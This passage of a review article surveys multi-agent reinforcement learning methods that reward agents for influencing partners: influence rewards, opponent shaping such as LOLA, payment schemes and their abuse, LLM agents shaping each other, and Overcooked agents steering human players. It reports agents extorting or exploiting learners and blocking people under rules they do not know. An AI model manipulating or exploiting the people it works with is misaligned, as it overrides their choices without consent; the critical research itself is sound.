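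A designer can prevent this by tying the reward to the truth. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar game, in which crewmates look for an imposter. It rewards a speaker according to how its message changes the surviving crewmates' beliefs about who the *true* imposter is. This works because the imposter's identity is available to the training program. A designer who wants to reward honest influence on people would usually not have the correct answer available in this way.

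### Learning a model of the others

The first two experiments required access to the other agents' policies, which independently built agents wouldn't have. In the third, each agent therefore trained a second network to predict all the others' next actions from their past actions and its own view of the game. The agent calculated its influence reward from these predictions. Influence was measured one step later, so no agent had to act first and every agent could influence every other. Jaques and colleagues note that rewarding influence only on visible partners could encourage agents to stay close together.

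Learning to predict others might by itself improve an agent's performance, so the comparison group had the same prediction network but no influence reward. These agents did better than agents with neither, and agents with both did better still.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions, with access to policies | 190 | 1,073 |
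| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

The figures are the group's final reward. *Inequity aversion*, an earlier method by Hughes and colleagues, penalises an agent when its reward differs too much from the rest of the group's. Jaques and colleagues write that influence beats it, but each version of their reward does so in only one of the two games. They also stress that agents need to see one another's rewards for inequity aversion, but only one another's actions for influence. That is true of the version with the learned model, which did worse than inequity aversion in Harvest. The two versions that did better there relied on access to the other agents' policies.

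The group total is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. In Harvest, the total goes up if one agent never learns to pick apples, because four pickers use up the supply more slowly than five. Jaques and colleagues followed earlier practice and left out runs where this happened. They also multiplied the totals by a measure of equality between the agents, and the influence agents still scored higher.

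An alternative to an influence reward is to reward each agent directly for the rewards the others receive. In the same experiments, this raised the group total, but the rewards were very unequal. In Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 points left at least one agent with a reward of zero or less. A designer who can observe everyone's reward can therefore get a high total without an influence reward, but may get it by having some agents clean the river for the rest.

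### Later influence rewards

Later researchers have mostly kept rewarding influence but changed what counts as influence. Du and colleagues reward an agent for being in situations where its actions could affect where its partners end up. They tested this on simulated particles that chase prey, spread out over landmarks or form a line. Their method scored higher than the reward of Jaques and colleagues in all three kinds of task, but only roughly equalled PMIC, another influence method, when three agents had to form a line. Of the weights they tried for the influence term in the chasing task with five predators (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5), 0.01 worked best. Agents can neglect the task if influence is weighted too heavily.

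These tasks are also a less demanding test of an influence reward than Cleanup and Harvest, which are social dilemmas where an agent may raise its own score by hindering another. In these tasks, all the agents share the same task reward, so an agent that hinders its partner also lowers its own score.

*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) goes back to a social dilemma, and tests three ways to pay for influence. Each of four agents has its own production line and can consume an item for 1 point or "explore". Exploring earns nothing at the time but eventually raises production for everybody, and an attempt is sure to succeed only if at least two agents explore at once. The agents influence one another through messages. In the general form of the reward, agent j receives

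$$r_j = \sum_{k \neq j}\big[\alpha\, PI_{j\to k} + \beta\, PI_{j\to k}\, r_k + \gamma\, VI_{j\to k}\big]$$

PI is the influence of j's message on what agent k does, r_k is k's own reward, and VI is the change in k's expected future reward caused by the message. The weights α and β have different meanings here than they did above. The α term is the original influence reward, the β term multiplies influence by k's own reward, and the γ term rewards j for increasing k's expected future reward.

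Kölle and colleagues trained agents with one term at a time, using three seeds. Agents with only the task reward failed to learn a successful policy. A curiosity reward helped, and adding any of the influence terms to it helped further. The β term gave the highest total and the most consistent results, while the plain influence term produced the most exploration. Under the β term, two agents did much of the exploring and the other two mostly consumed. This may be a sensible division of labour, but it looks a little like the Cleanup solutions in which some agents work for the others.

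The β term can reward harmful influence because it uses the partner's reward, not the change in that reward. Suppose a message cuts the partner's reward from 10 to 5. The influence, measured by KL divergence, is positive, and so is the remaining reward of 5, so the speaker is still rewarded for the message. The γ term would penalise the speaker for the same message if the loss showed up in the partner's expected future reward. Kölle and colleagues tested the three terms on one small task with small networks and fairly short training, so their ranking of the terms may not hold elsewhere.

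*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the two main weaknesses of the original reward, which misses delayed effects and also rewards harmful ones. In its example of a team of predators, one predator can help another by moving aside so that its teammate reaches a better position several steps later. It can also have a large effect on its teammate by getting in the way.

For each action, their program uses a learned model of the game to play out what would happen over the next few steps. It then repeats this with up to 64 alternative actions, letting the other agents react according to their own policies each time. The influence score is a weighted average of the differences between where the teammates end up in the real and the alternative versions:

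$$C = w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2 + \dots + w_H D_H$$

Here D_h is the difference after h steps, averaged over the teammates and the alternative actions. H is how many steps ahead the score covers, and w_h is the weight on step h. The program rescales this score and multiplies it by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the team did better at that step than expected. If the team did worse, the gate moves towards 0 and the influence adds little to the reward.

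On six StarCraft battles, teams trained this way won 86.0% of games on average, compared with 78.1% for teams trained with Du and colleagues' method and 73.3% for teams with no influence reward. Teams trained with PMIC, which encourages coordinated behaviour in high-scoring games and discourages it in low-scoring ones, won 69.4%. An influence reward can therefore do worse than none, even when its designers have tried to align it with the task.

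Yu and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. In the predator task, the full method scored 57.6, compared with 47.3 without the gate and 41.8 when it looked only one step ahead. On three StarCraft maps, the win rate was 88.8% for the full method, 84.4% without the gate, 82.5% with only one step, and 75.6% with no influence reward. Looking further ahead helped more than filtering out harmful influence, and rewarding influence without the filter was better than not rewarding it at all. This is some evidence that harmful influence is not the main problem when all the agents share a goal.

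Predicting influence too many steps ahead gave worse results than not using influence at all. On the same three maps, the win rate peaked at three steps, then fell to 74.7% at eight and 68.2% at ten. Errors in the learned model build up with every predicted step. By ten steps, the model was no better than chance at distinguishing actions with large effects from those with small ones, so the agents were optimising for noise. A reward for slow changes in a partner's habits, which might take hundreds of steps, would need a much more accurate model.

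One weakness of the gate, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that it depends on the team's performance rather than each agent's. If one agent gets in its teammate's way while a third wins the battle, the gate opens for all of them. The gate also needs a reward that the whole team shares. In Cleanup, each agent has its own reward, so someone would first have to add them up, and Jaques and colleagues designed their method to work without access to other agents' rewards.

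*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different baseline. It predicts how much an action will change the parts of the environment that respond directly to it, then subtracts the average change over the agent's current policy. An action with a below-average effect therefore lowers the agent's reward. The term encourages agents to affect their environment, whether or not the effect is good.

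### Paying a robot to respond to people

The methods so far pay an agent for affecting others. Jiang and colleagues pay it for *being affected*. Their learning agent receives

$$r_t = \phi\, T_t + r^{task}_t$$

where T_t is their transfer-entropy term, H(P⁻) − H(P⁺). The weight φ is +10 for a "positive" agent, 0 for a neutral one and −10 for a "negative" one. A positive agent gains by responding clearly to its partner, and affects the partner only indirectly. A partner who can see that the robot reacts to them can work out what it is doing and plan accordingly.

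Likewise, the negative weight penalises the agent for letting itself be influenced. It does nothing to stop the agent from influencing its partner, so it is not an influence penalty in the usual sense.

The test was a game in a corridor five squares wide and eleven long. Two players start at opposite ends. Each has a random goal, either to meet the other player or to pass them, and neither knows the other's goal. Each turn, both step forward and choose to go left, right or straight on. After five turns they reach the same row, where they meet if they are on the same square and pass otherwise. A player gets 10 points for achieving its goal and −10 for failing. Both can win if their goals agree, but exactly one wins if they differ.

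Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of agents against each other for 30,000 games and repeated this with six random seeds. The table gives the final averages.

| Pair | Joint success when goals agree | Wins when goals differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive and positive | 91.72% | 49.95% and 50.05% |
| Neutral and positive | 76.97% | 63.38% and 36.62% |
| Positive and negative | 65.50% | 43.49% and 56.51% |
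| Neutral and neutral | 63.50% | 48.31% and 51.69% |
| Neutral and negative | 51.39% | 51.03% and 48.97% |
| Negative and negative | 49.70% | 49.84% and 50.16% |

When the goals agreed, two positive agents succeeded in 91.72% of games, two neutral agents in 63.50% and two negative agents in 49.70%. Players who move at random would succeed in 50%, so two negative agents did no better than chance. The results for neutral pairs had a standard deviation of almost 11 percentage points between runs, but the gap between neutral and positive pairs is much larger, at about 28 points.

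Being easy to read puts a positive agent at a disadvantage when goals conflict. It won only 36.62% of such games against a neutral agent and lost the rest. The neutral agent could use the positive agent's clear responses to get its own way. Jiang and colleagues think this is a good property for a robot, which should give way to a person whose goal conflicts with its own. They also say that two positive agents compete more fairly because each wins about half the time, but two copies of the same kind of agent should split the wins about evenly, and the two negative agents did so too.

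There is also some direct evidence that the partner changed. The neutral agent earned points only for achieving its goal, but its actions depended more on its partner's behaviour when the partner was positive. Its transfer entropy averaged 0.75 bits with a positive partner, 0.56 with a neutral one and 0.44 with a negative one. The results varied a lot, but the averages differ in the direction one would expect if a responsive partner is worth paying attention to.

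### What the entropy term rewarded

It is less clear why the positive agents did so well. The difference H(P⁻) − H(P⁺) can be negative, in which case a positive weight would make the term a penalty and a negative weight would make it a bonus. Jiang and colleagues also rescale the term linearly to the range 0 to 10, which removes the sign but keeps the order and relative spacing of the values.

In the trained agents, the difference H(P⁻) − H(P⁺) should not have been negative. An agent that ignores its partner in this game cannot tell which of its three moves is best, and Jiang and colleagues found that H(P⁻) was always at its maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The difference was therefore 1.585 − H(P⁺), and an agent could increase it only by becoming more certain of its move after seeing the partner.

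This makes one of their checks puzzling. They trained agents with a simpler reward for low H(P⁺) alone, and two such agents succeeded together in just 67.09% of games, which they take as evidence that the full measure matters. But if H(P⁻) is constant, the two rewards differ only by a constant, which doesn't change the best policy in a game with a fixed number of turns. H(P⁻) may have varied earlier in training, or the scaling of the two terms may have differed. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, so it is uncertain whether transfer entropy itself produced the gain.

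### People in the corridor

Jiang and colleagues then replaced one of the agents with a person. In the virtual study, 26 people each played 100 games on a screen against each of the three kinds of agent, in random order. All three had learned by playing against a neutral agent, which stood in for a typical human. The experimenters told participants that one of the opponents might be a real person, and compared results over the last 20 games.

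When goals agreed, people did best with the positive agent and worst with the negative one. When goals conflicted, they again did best against the positive agent, and their results did not differ significantly between the neutral and negative agents. This matches the simulations. In a survey, slightly more people found the positive agent easy to understand and humanlike, but none of the survey differences between the agents were statistically significant.

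The significance levels that Jiang and colleagues report for the virtual study are not reliable, although the pattern in that study may well be real. Before comparing the groups, they used the Shapiro–Wilk test to check whether the data followed a normal distribution. A very small p-value in this test is evidence against normality. Their p-values were all below 0.0001, but they took them to show that the data were normal and chose their next test on that basis. They interpreted the same kind of result correctly in the robot study.

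In the robot study, ten people walked towards a real robot in a space 2.5 metres wide and 6.5 metres long. Each did 80 rounds with the positive policy and 80 with the negative one. When goals agreed, people succeeded much more often with the positive robot, as in the earlier tests. But when goals conflicted, people did moderately better against the negative robot.

Jiang and colleagues suggest several explanations. The players no longer took turns, and people could walk faster than the robot and pick up cues that its grid-based policy ignored. Some may have stopped at what they considered a polite distance and thought they had met the robot, while the system recorded a pass. Others may have been tired after 160 rounds in about 90 minutes. With ten participants, a few unusual people could also have shifted the average. The study had no neutral robot, so it can't show whether the positive policy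 helped cooperation or the negative policy harmed it. For the same reason, it can't show which policy caused the reversal in competition.

The cooperative benefit appeared in simulation, on a screen and in a real corridor, but the claim that a responsive robot gives way to people in a conflict held only in simulation and on a screen. A designer who wants a robot to yield would be safer including yielding in the task reward than expecting it to follow from making the robot easy to read.

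## Incentives to change how a partner plans and learns

The influence rewards in the last section cover the partner's next action, or at most its next few steps. But a partner that learns from one encounter may behave differently in the next. Whether a learning agent has an incentive to make use of this depends on how many encounters its objective includes and whether that objective accounts for the partner's learning.

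### Steering a partner between rounds

Xie and colleagues assume that the partner keeps one latent strategy, z, throughout a round and may change it before the next, depending on the old strategy and what happened in the round. To infer z, the agent trains two neural networks. An *encoder* compresses the agent's record of the last round into a short list of numbers, which a *decoder* uses to predict the states and rewards of the next round. The list improves these predictions only if it captures what the partner is about to do, so nobody has to label the strategies. The agent's policy then takes the list as an input.

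This only lets the agent adapt to its partner. The incentive to steer comes from adding up reward across rounds:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, z^{i})\right]$$

Here θ denotes the parameters of the agent's policy, i is the round number and H is the length of a round. The agent's behaviour in round i affects the partner's strategy in round i + 1, which affects the reward in that round. The agent therefore gains by ending a round in a way that leads the partner to a strategy convenient for the agent.

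Xie and colleagues compared this agent with a short-sighted version that maximised only the current round's reward. In one simulation, the agent chased a hidden target that moved one way around a circle if the agent ended the round inside it, and the other way if the agent ended outside. The short-sighted version learned to reach the target wherever it was. The full version deliberately overshot or undershot the target to keep it close to the agent's starting point.

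In another experiment, two robot arms played air hockey. One arm blocked, and the other always shot away from where the first had last blocked. The full version blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for an ordinary learner that settled on defending one half of the table. Blocks on the left earned a bonus. The short-sighted version faced equal numbers of shots to the left, middle and right, but the full version got its opponent to shoot left 41% of the time, which raised its average reward from 1.0 to 1.15 a round. The opponent never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so at most 50% of its shots could have gone left.

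In the other simulations, every partner strategy was equally good for the agent, and steering brought no advantage. Steering was not tested on people in this work because the full version was too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when a person's shot was imperfect. The short-sighted version blocked 29 of 40 shots by a human expert, compared with 18 for the ordinary learner.

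### Rewarding a stable partner

Learning how a partner moves between strategies takes a lot of data. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, suggest rewarding the agent for stopping its partner from moving between them at all:

$$R_{total} = (1-\beta)\,R_{task} + \beta\,R_{stable}, \qquad R_{stable} = -d(z^{j}, z^{j-1})$$

The distance d compares the partner's predicted strategies in two consecutive rounds. In most tests, d was 1 if the predicted strategy had changed and 0 otherwise.

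In one test, a fast car repeatedly had to overtake a slow one before an obstacle in the middle lane. If the fast car passed on the left early enough, the slow car moved right in the next round. Otherwise, the slow car cut into whichever lane the fast car had last used. The agent with the stability reward learned to pass on the left every time and was the only one to learn to avoid all collisions. In a simpler test with three partner strategies, the task reward was highest when β, the weight on stability, was between 0.4 and 0.8. Below that range, the agent didn't learn to stabilise its partner, and above it, the agent neglected the task.

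The stability reward compares the partner's strategy with its own previous strategy, so an agent also earns the full reward when the partner would not have changed anyway. The reward does not depend on whether the strategy is good for the partner. Wang and colleagues say that stabilising should not reduce the agent's task reward in the long run if the agent can hold its partner to a strategy that is at least as good for the agent as any other. A recommender with this reward would be explicitly rewarded for making its users predictable, which Krueger and colleagues worried a click-prediction score would encourage by accident. All the partners in these tests were simulated, and each followed a rule that allowed the agent to stabilise it.

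### Shaping how the partner learns

If the partner is also in training, an agent can try to influence what the partner learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, even when the two agents could cooperate. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA.

Let θ¹ and θ² be the settings of the agent's and the partner's policies, and V¹ and V² their expected returns. An ordinary learner treats θ² as fixed and adjusts θ¹ to raise V¹. A LOLA agent first predicts the partner's next learning step, Δθ², and maximises what its own return will be afterwards:

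$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1, \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

The symbol ∇ means the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and η sets the size of the partner's step. The last term in the approximation is what the agent gains from the partner's learning. The partner's step aims to increase its own return against θ¹, so the agent can change that step by changing its own policy. LOLA differentiates through Δθ² to find which policy change would increase the agent's return.

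The *iterated prisoner's dilemma* shows what this does. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p if the partner cooperated in the last round and q if the partner defected. By cooperating, the partner loses 1 point now and gains 2(p − q) points on average in the next round. Without discounting, the partner's learning moves towards cooperation if p − q is more than one half. Unlike an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent takes into account how its choice of p and q affects the partner's learning, so it has a reason to make its cooperation conditional. The best-known conditional strategy is *tit-for-tat*,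 which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move (p = 1, q = 0).

The same reasoning also allows what game theorists call *extortion*. If p = 0.6 and q = 0, the partner still does better by always cooperating (−1.8 a round) than by always defecting (−2). When the partner cooperates, the agent gets −0.6 a round, more than it would from mutual cooperation.

In 50 training runs, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the score for constant defection, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this rediscovery of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers.

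When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and its partner −1.54. In the same experiments, two ordinary learners got −1.99 each and two LOLA agents −1.04 each. The LOLA agent's partner did better than it would have with another ordinary learner but worse than under mutual cooperation, so whether LOLA helped or exploited it depends on which outcome is the baseline.

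LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and requires the partner's policy parameters and learning rule. An agent can estimate the parameters from the partner's behaviour, but this works less well. In a game where players should leave each other's coins alone, LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when given the parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. A successor, M-FOS, by Lu and colleagues, needs no explicit model of the partner. It treats the partner's series of learning steps as one long game and learns by trial and error how to influence the partner.

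### Paying the partner

An agent can also change what its partner learns by adding to the partner's reward. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, give every agent a payment rule as well as a policy. Partner j is trained on

$$r^{j}_{total} = r^{j}_{game} + \sum_{i \neq j} r^{i \to j}$$

where r^{i→j} is what agent i pays j, depending on what i observes and what the others do. The agents play an episode, the recipients learn from it, and all of them play again. Each payer then adjusts its rule to raise its own game reward in the *second* episode, minus a charge for the payments in the first. If paying were just another action, an ordinary learner would struggle to discover its value, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes.

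In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever. Moving to the lever costs 1 point, so the best joint score for two agents is 9. Ordinary learners scored below zero. Agents with payment rules came close to 9, and close to 8 in a version where two agents had to pull the lever. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner.

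Two agents that could pay each other in reward also learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But when Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner, the payer defected and the learner cooperated, and their joint score was about −3. The learner earned fewer game points than it would have under mutual defection. The payments made up for this in the reward it was trained on, so it's debatable whether the learner was exploited. The payments are a wage if they are worth something to the learner or its owner, but if they are only numbers in a training program, the payer has changed what the learner pursues without giving it anything of value.

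Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such misuse, and agents in their scheme can't refuse a reward from another agent. Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, tested several ways to abuse the scheme with simulated robots. In one, the manipulator kept rewarding the others but ignored the rewards they gave it, and it consistently earned more than they did. In the two-player Escape Room, this also helped the group, which reached the best joint score after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, perhaps because one robot ignored rewards for pulling the lever, which settled who would pull it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the manipulator got its own best payoff but lowered the joint score.

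In another attack, the manipulator sent the other robots a fake payment of 50 whatever they did. Their success rate fell sharply once they stopped exploring, after about 1,800 episodes. Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the recipients stopped learning because the payment was far larger than every other reward. The payments may also have given the robots a reason to stay in the game. If a payment arrived at every step, a robot that left through the door would end the game and lose the payments still to come.

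### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping between two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The partner updated its policy after every 20 rounds. The *shaper* updated only after 100 rounds, on the total reward it had earned while the partner was learning. It could see only the last moves and how often each outcome had occurred, not the partner's settings.

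The experiments used four simple games: the prisoner's dilemma; matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss; Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve; and Stag Hunt, where both do best by hunting a stag together but hunting a hare alone is safer. They also included a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper, but not its partner, earned most from mutual cooperation.

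| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper paid to cooperate | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The figures are average rewards per round, on a different scale from LOLA's. The same shaping method led to exploitation in the first three games and cooperation in the last two, depending on the shaper's payoffs.

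The result in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is worse for the partner than extortion. An extorted partner does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, but this partner ended up with 0.10 points a round when always defecting would have earned it at least 1. The shaper cut back its own cooperation early in training, held it steady for a while to keep the partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. These results come from one small model that answered with a single symbol. Shaping may be easier or harder between models that can negotiate or make promises.

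*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the idea to the partner's beliefs rather than its policy settings. Depending on its reward, the shaper moves those beliefs towards cooperation or confusion. The method could improve behaviour in controlled games with partly shared interests, but was unreliable in more complex games with hidden roles.

Another approach, Advantage Alignment, builds reciprocity into the learning rule. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which Duque and colleagues derived. For two agents it is

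$$A^{*}_t = A^{1}_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^{1}_k\right) A^{2}_t$$

A¹ and A² are *advantages*, which measure how much better an outcome is for each agent than that agent expected. If the agent has done well recently, the sum in brackets is positive and the formula favours actions that benefit the partner. If the agent has done badly, the sum is negative and the formula favours actions that harm the partner.

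*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapts this rule to language models. Ordinary training consistently made several families of models greedy in social dilemmas. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors, and resisted agents trained to exploit them.

In most of these experiments, a self-interested shaper took advantage of an ordinary learner, while agents that shaped each other, or returned what they received, cooperated. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) offer an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained models against varied partners, which taught the models to adapt to a new partner within a single episode. This made them open to extortion, because a partner can steer a model that adapts to it. When two such models were paired, each had a reason to shape the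 other, and the pressure from both sides led them to cooperate, whereas an ordinary learner puts no such pressure on a shaper.

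## Influence on partners in the Overcooked kitchen game

Most of the partners in the last section followed a fixed rule or a known learning algorithm. People do neither, and an agent can't practise on them for millions of steps. Overcooked is convenient for testing influence on people because its rules are simple and the cooks constantly depend on each other. Researchers have tried to produce influence there with the task reward alone, with an added influence reward, and with a reward for giving the partner more control over what happens. Scores from different studies aren't comparable because the kitchens, point schemes and partners differ.

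### A tactic assembled from recordings

Hong and colleagues trained their agents entirely on recordings of pairs of people cooking. In this approach, called *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent takes no actions during training and has to work out from the recordings which actions would have led to high reward. The researchers chose it because trial and error with real people can be unsafe, and because a hand-built simulation of a person is unlikely to reproduce the biases that make people's play imperfect.

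The recorded players rarely tried to change what their partner was doing. They mostly took the next available job, and none left a plate for their partner to use. The trained agent learned to leave plates for its partner because the recordings contained both halves of the tactic. In one recording, a player holding a plate decides to fetch onions instead and drops the plate on a counter. In another, a player sees a plate within reach, stops what they were doing and plates a soup.

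Training joins the halves by passing value backwards. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s, from the relation

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

where a_{t+1} is the action the agent's current policy would choose next, which may differ from what the recorded player did. Suppose a soup earns 40 points if the partner delivers it, and that the delivery comes 15 steps after a plate is lying within the partner's reach. With γ = 0.99, that situation is worth 40 × 0.99^15, or 34.4 points. Dropping a plate there is then worth 0.99 × 34.4, or 34.1, even if no soup came of it in the game where somebody dropped one. An imitator would learn only that players occasionally drop plates.

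The two situations don't have to be identical. Hong and colleagues describe each state with 64 numbers, many of them distances from the learning agent to things such as its partner, the pot and the closest plate, so similar moments from different games give the network similar inputs.

Learning from recordings has a known danger, which is that the agent may overrate an action nobody tried and never find out. Hong and colleagues used a method called conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the training error:

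$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right)$$

Both averages run over the recordings, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the penalty lowers the highest estimates in each state and raises the estimates for actions that people took. The penalty does not rule out the plate tactic, because people had taken each of its steps and only the combination was new.

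The experiment used recordings of 20 games of 1,200 steps under the ordinary rules, plus five in which one player earned a little extra for moving ingredients onto counters and the other didn't know about it. The experimenters then recalculated the reward at every recorded step under two new rules. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where one cook is better placed for some jobs than the other, a soup earned double if the partner delivered it. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass things across a counter, a soup earned double if it contained only tomatoes.

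Ten people then played 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of kitchen and training method. The comparison agents were one trained to imitate all the recordings, one trained to imitate the ten highest-scoring games, and one trained in a simulator alongside a population of other programs. Offline learning scored highest under the ordinary rules and both new ones. Science News reported that it averaged about 220 points when the partner's deliveries counted double, roughly 50% more than the best alternative, and about 165 with the tomato bonus, roughly twice the best alternative.

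A higher score doesn't show that the partner changed, since the agent might just be a better cook. Hong and colleagues take it as a sign of improving coordination that pairs earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. But every game starts with empty pots, and nobody can serve soup until someone has filled a pot and waited for it to cook, so some of this increase would appear with any agent. The game in which a person drops an onion to use the plate that the agent has left is better evidence, but it is only one example. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist at the University of Southern California who was not involved, told Science News that he wished for better documentation of the behaviour in the recordings and of exactly how the method changed what people did.

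### Blocking the onions only while it works

A second experiment studied habits that last longer than one plate. It used two kitchens where the cooks can get in each other's way, and tomato soup again earned double. In the 20 games recorded for each kitchen, one player knew about the bonus and the other knew only that they were missing some information. The informed players had a reason to influence their partners, so these recordings may contain attempts at influence, unlike the first set, which had none.

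To decide when to block, the agent has to know whether its partner is after onions. Hong and colleagues trained an encoder f to turn the recent history h, the last four states, into eight numbers z that stand for the partner's latent strategy. As in Xie and colleagues' method, the encoder learns alongside a decoder d, which here predicts the partner's next action b:

$$\max_{f,\,d}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log d(b \mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\Big]$$

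The first term favours a z that makes the partner's next move easy to predict. In the second, p_0 is the estimate of the strategy from the previous step, so this term penalises abrupt changes in the estimate. Unlike Xie and colleagues' encoder, this one updates its estimate during play, which matters because a person may stop handling onions halfway through a game.

The policy and the Q-values then take z as an additional input. In a game that Hong and colleagues illustrate, the agent blocks the onions only until its partner turns to the tomatoes, then returns to its own work. With z as an input, the task reward was enough to produce this timing.

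The same ten people took part. Agents that used the partner's past behaviour did far better than an imitator or the plain offline learner. One of these agents received the history directly, with no separate training to represent the strategy, and scored noticeably lower than the agent with the encoder, even though both had the same information. Hong and colleagues think training is easier when one network infers the partner's strategy and another chooses how to respond. An offline version of Xie and colleagues' method also did worse. Science News reports an average gain of roughly 50% from inferring the partner's strategy.

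As a control, the experimenters replaced the person with the scripted onion-fetching partner. All the agents then scored about the same, so the encoder agent's advantage with people must have come from how it dealt with partners who vary their behaviour, not from being better at cooking.

The agent's gain could have come from influencing its partner or just from adapting to them. For example, an agent that can tell a person is about to fetch a plate can fetch an onion instead. The control partner followed a script that always went for onions, so the agent could neither adapt to it nor influence it. A partner who switched between onions and tomatoes on a fixed timetable would have separated the two explanations, because the agent could have adapted to the switches but not influenced them. The example of blocking, and the report in Science News that people eventually left the onions alone,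 suggest that at least some of the gain came from influence.

### Improvement by a rule the partner doesn't know

Hong and colleagues describe their aim as steering poor players towards better play, but the people in the test games did not know the new scoring rules. Someone who makes onion soup because every soup seems to be worth 20 points is playing sensibly by the rule they know, and poorly only by the rule given to the agent.

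Whether the influence helped can depend on which rule is used to score it. Suppose a pair would deliver eight onion soups without blocking, but only six tomato soups with it, because blocking takes time. The score then rises from 160 to 240 under the agent's rule but falls from 160 to 120 under the partner's. A partner who learned about the bonus afterwards might well be pleased, since both cooks share the points. However, the quickest way to improve the partner's play would have been to tell them about the bonus, which the game's actions don't allow.

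The setting is a fair model of an agent that knows more than its partner and can't explain what it knows, but it is just as fair a model of an agent with the wrong objective, because the training method is the same in both cases. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that lacks knowledge, especially of what people value, can make them perform worse by trying to make them perform better. They want such agents to represent their own uncertainty, but the agents in these experiments did not represent any uncertainty about the scoring rule. The problem would be greater if the partner cared about which job they did, because then even the full scoring rule wouldn't determine what counts as improvement.

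The partner may also accept the agent's goal but object to its method. Micah Carroll told Science News that the field has not yet given people a way to specify which kinds of influence they accept. He gave the example of someone who is happy for an AI system to argue for a strategy but not to force it on them. In Overcooked, that would mean letting the agent influence its partner with the plate but not by blocking the path, although the same task reward leads to both and one may earn more than the other.

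### Paying for a teammate's follow-up

In kitchens where a soup needs a long chain of steps by different cooks, an agent trained on task reward may never discover the chain. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) adds an influence reward to help the agent find it. The original social influence reward counts any change in a partner's next action, while this one counts only a particular kind of response, which need not be immediate.

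At each step, the program picks out a *salient action* a*_t, the action it expects to change the kitchen most, judging by where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. The event y_j occurs if teammate j takes that action at least once in the next K steps. Agent i then receives

$$r^{inf}_{i,t} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\Big(q_{i\to j}\big(y_j = 1 \mid o_t, a^i_t\big) - \omega_j\big(y_j = 1 \mid o_t\big),\; 0\Big)$$

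where n is the number of cooks and o_t is what all of them observe. The network ω_j predicts the event from the observations alone, and q_{i→j} predicts it from the observations and agent i's latest action. The difference is how much that action raised the predicted chance of a follow-up. With more than two cooks, the agent receives the average over its teammates, including those at the far end of the kitchen.

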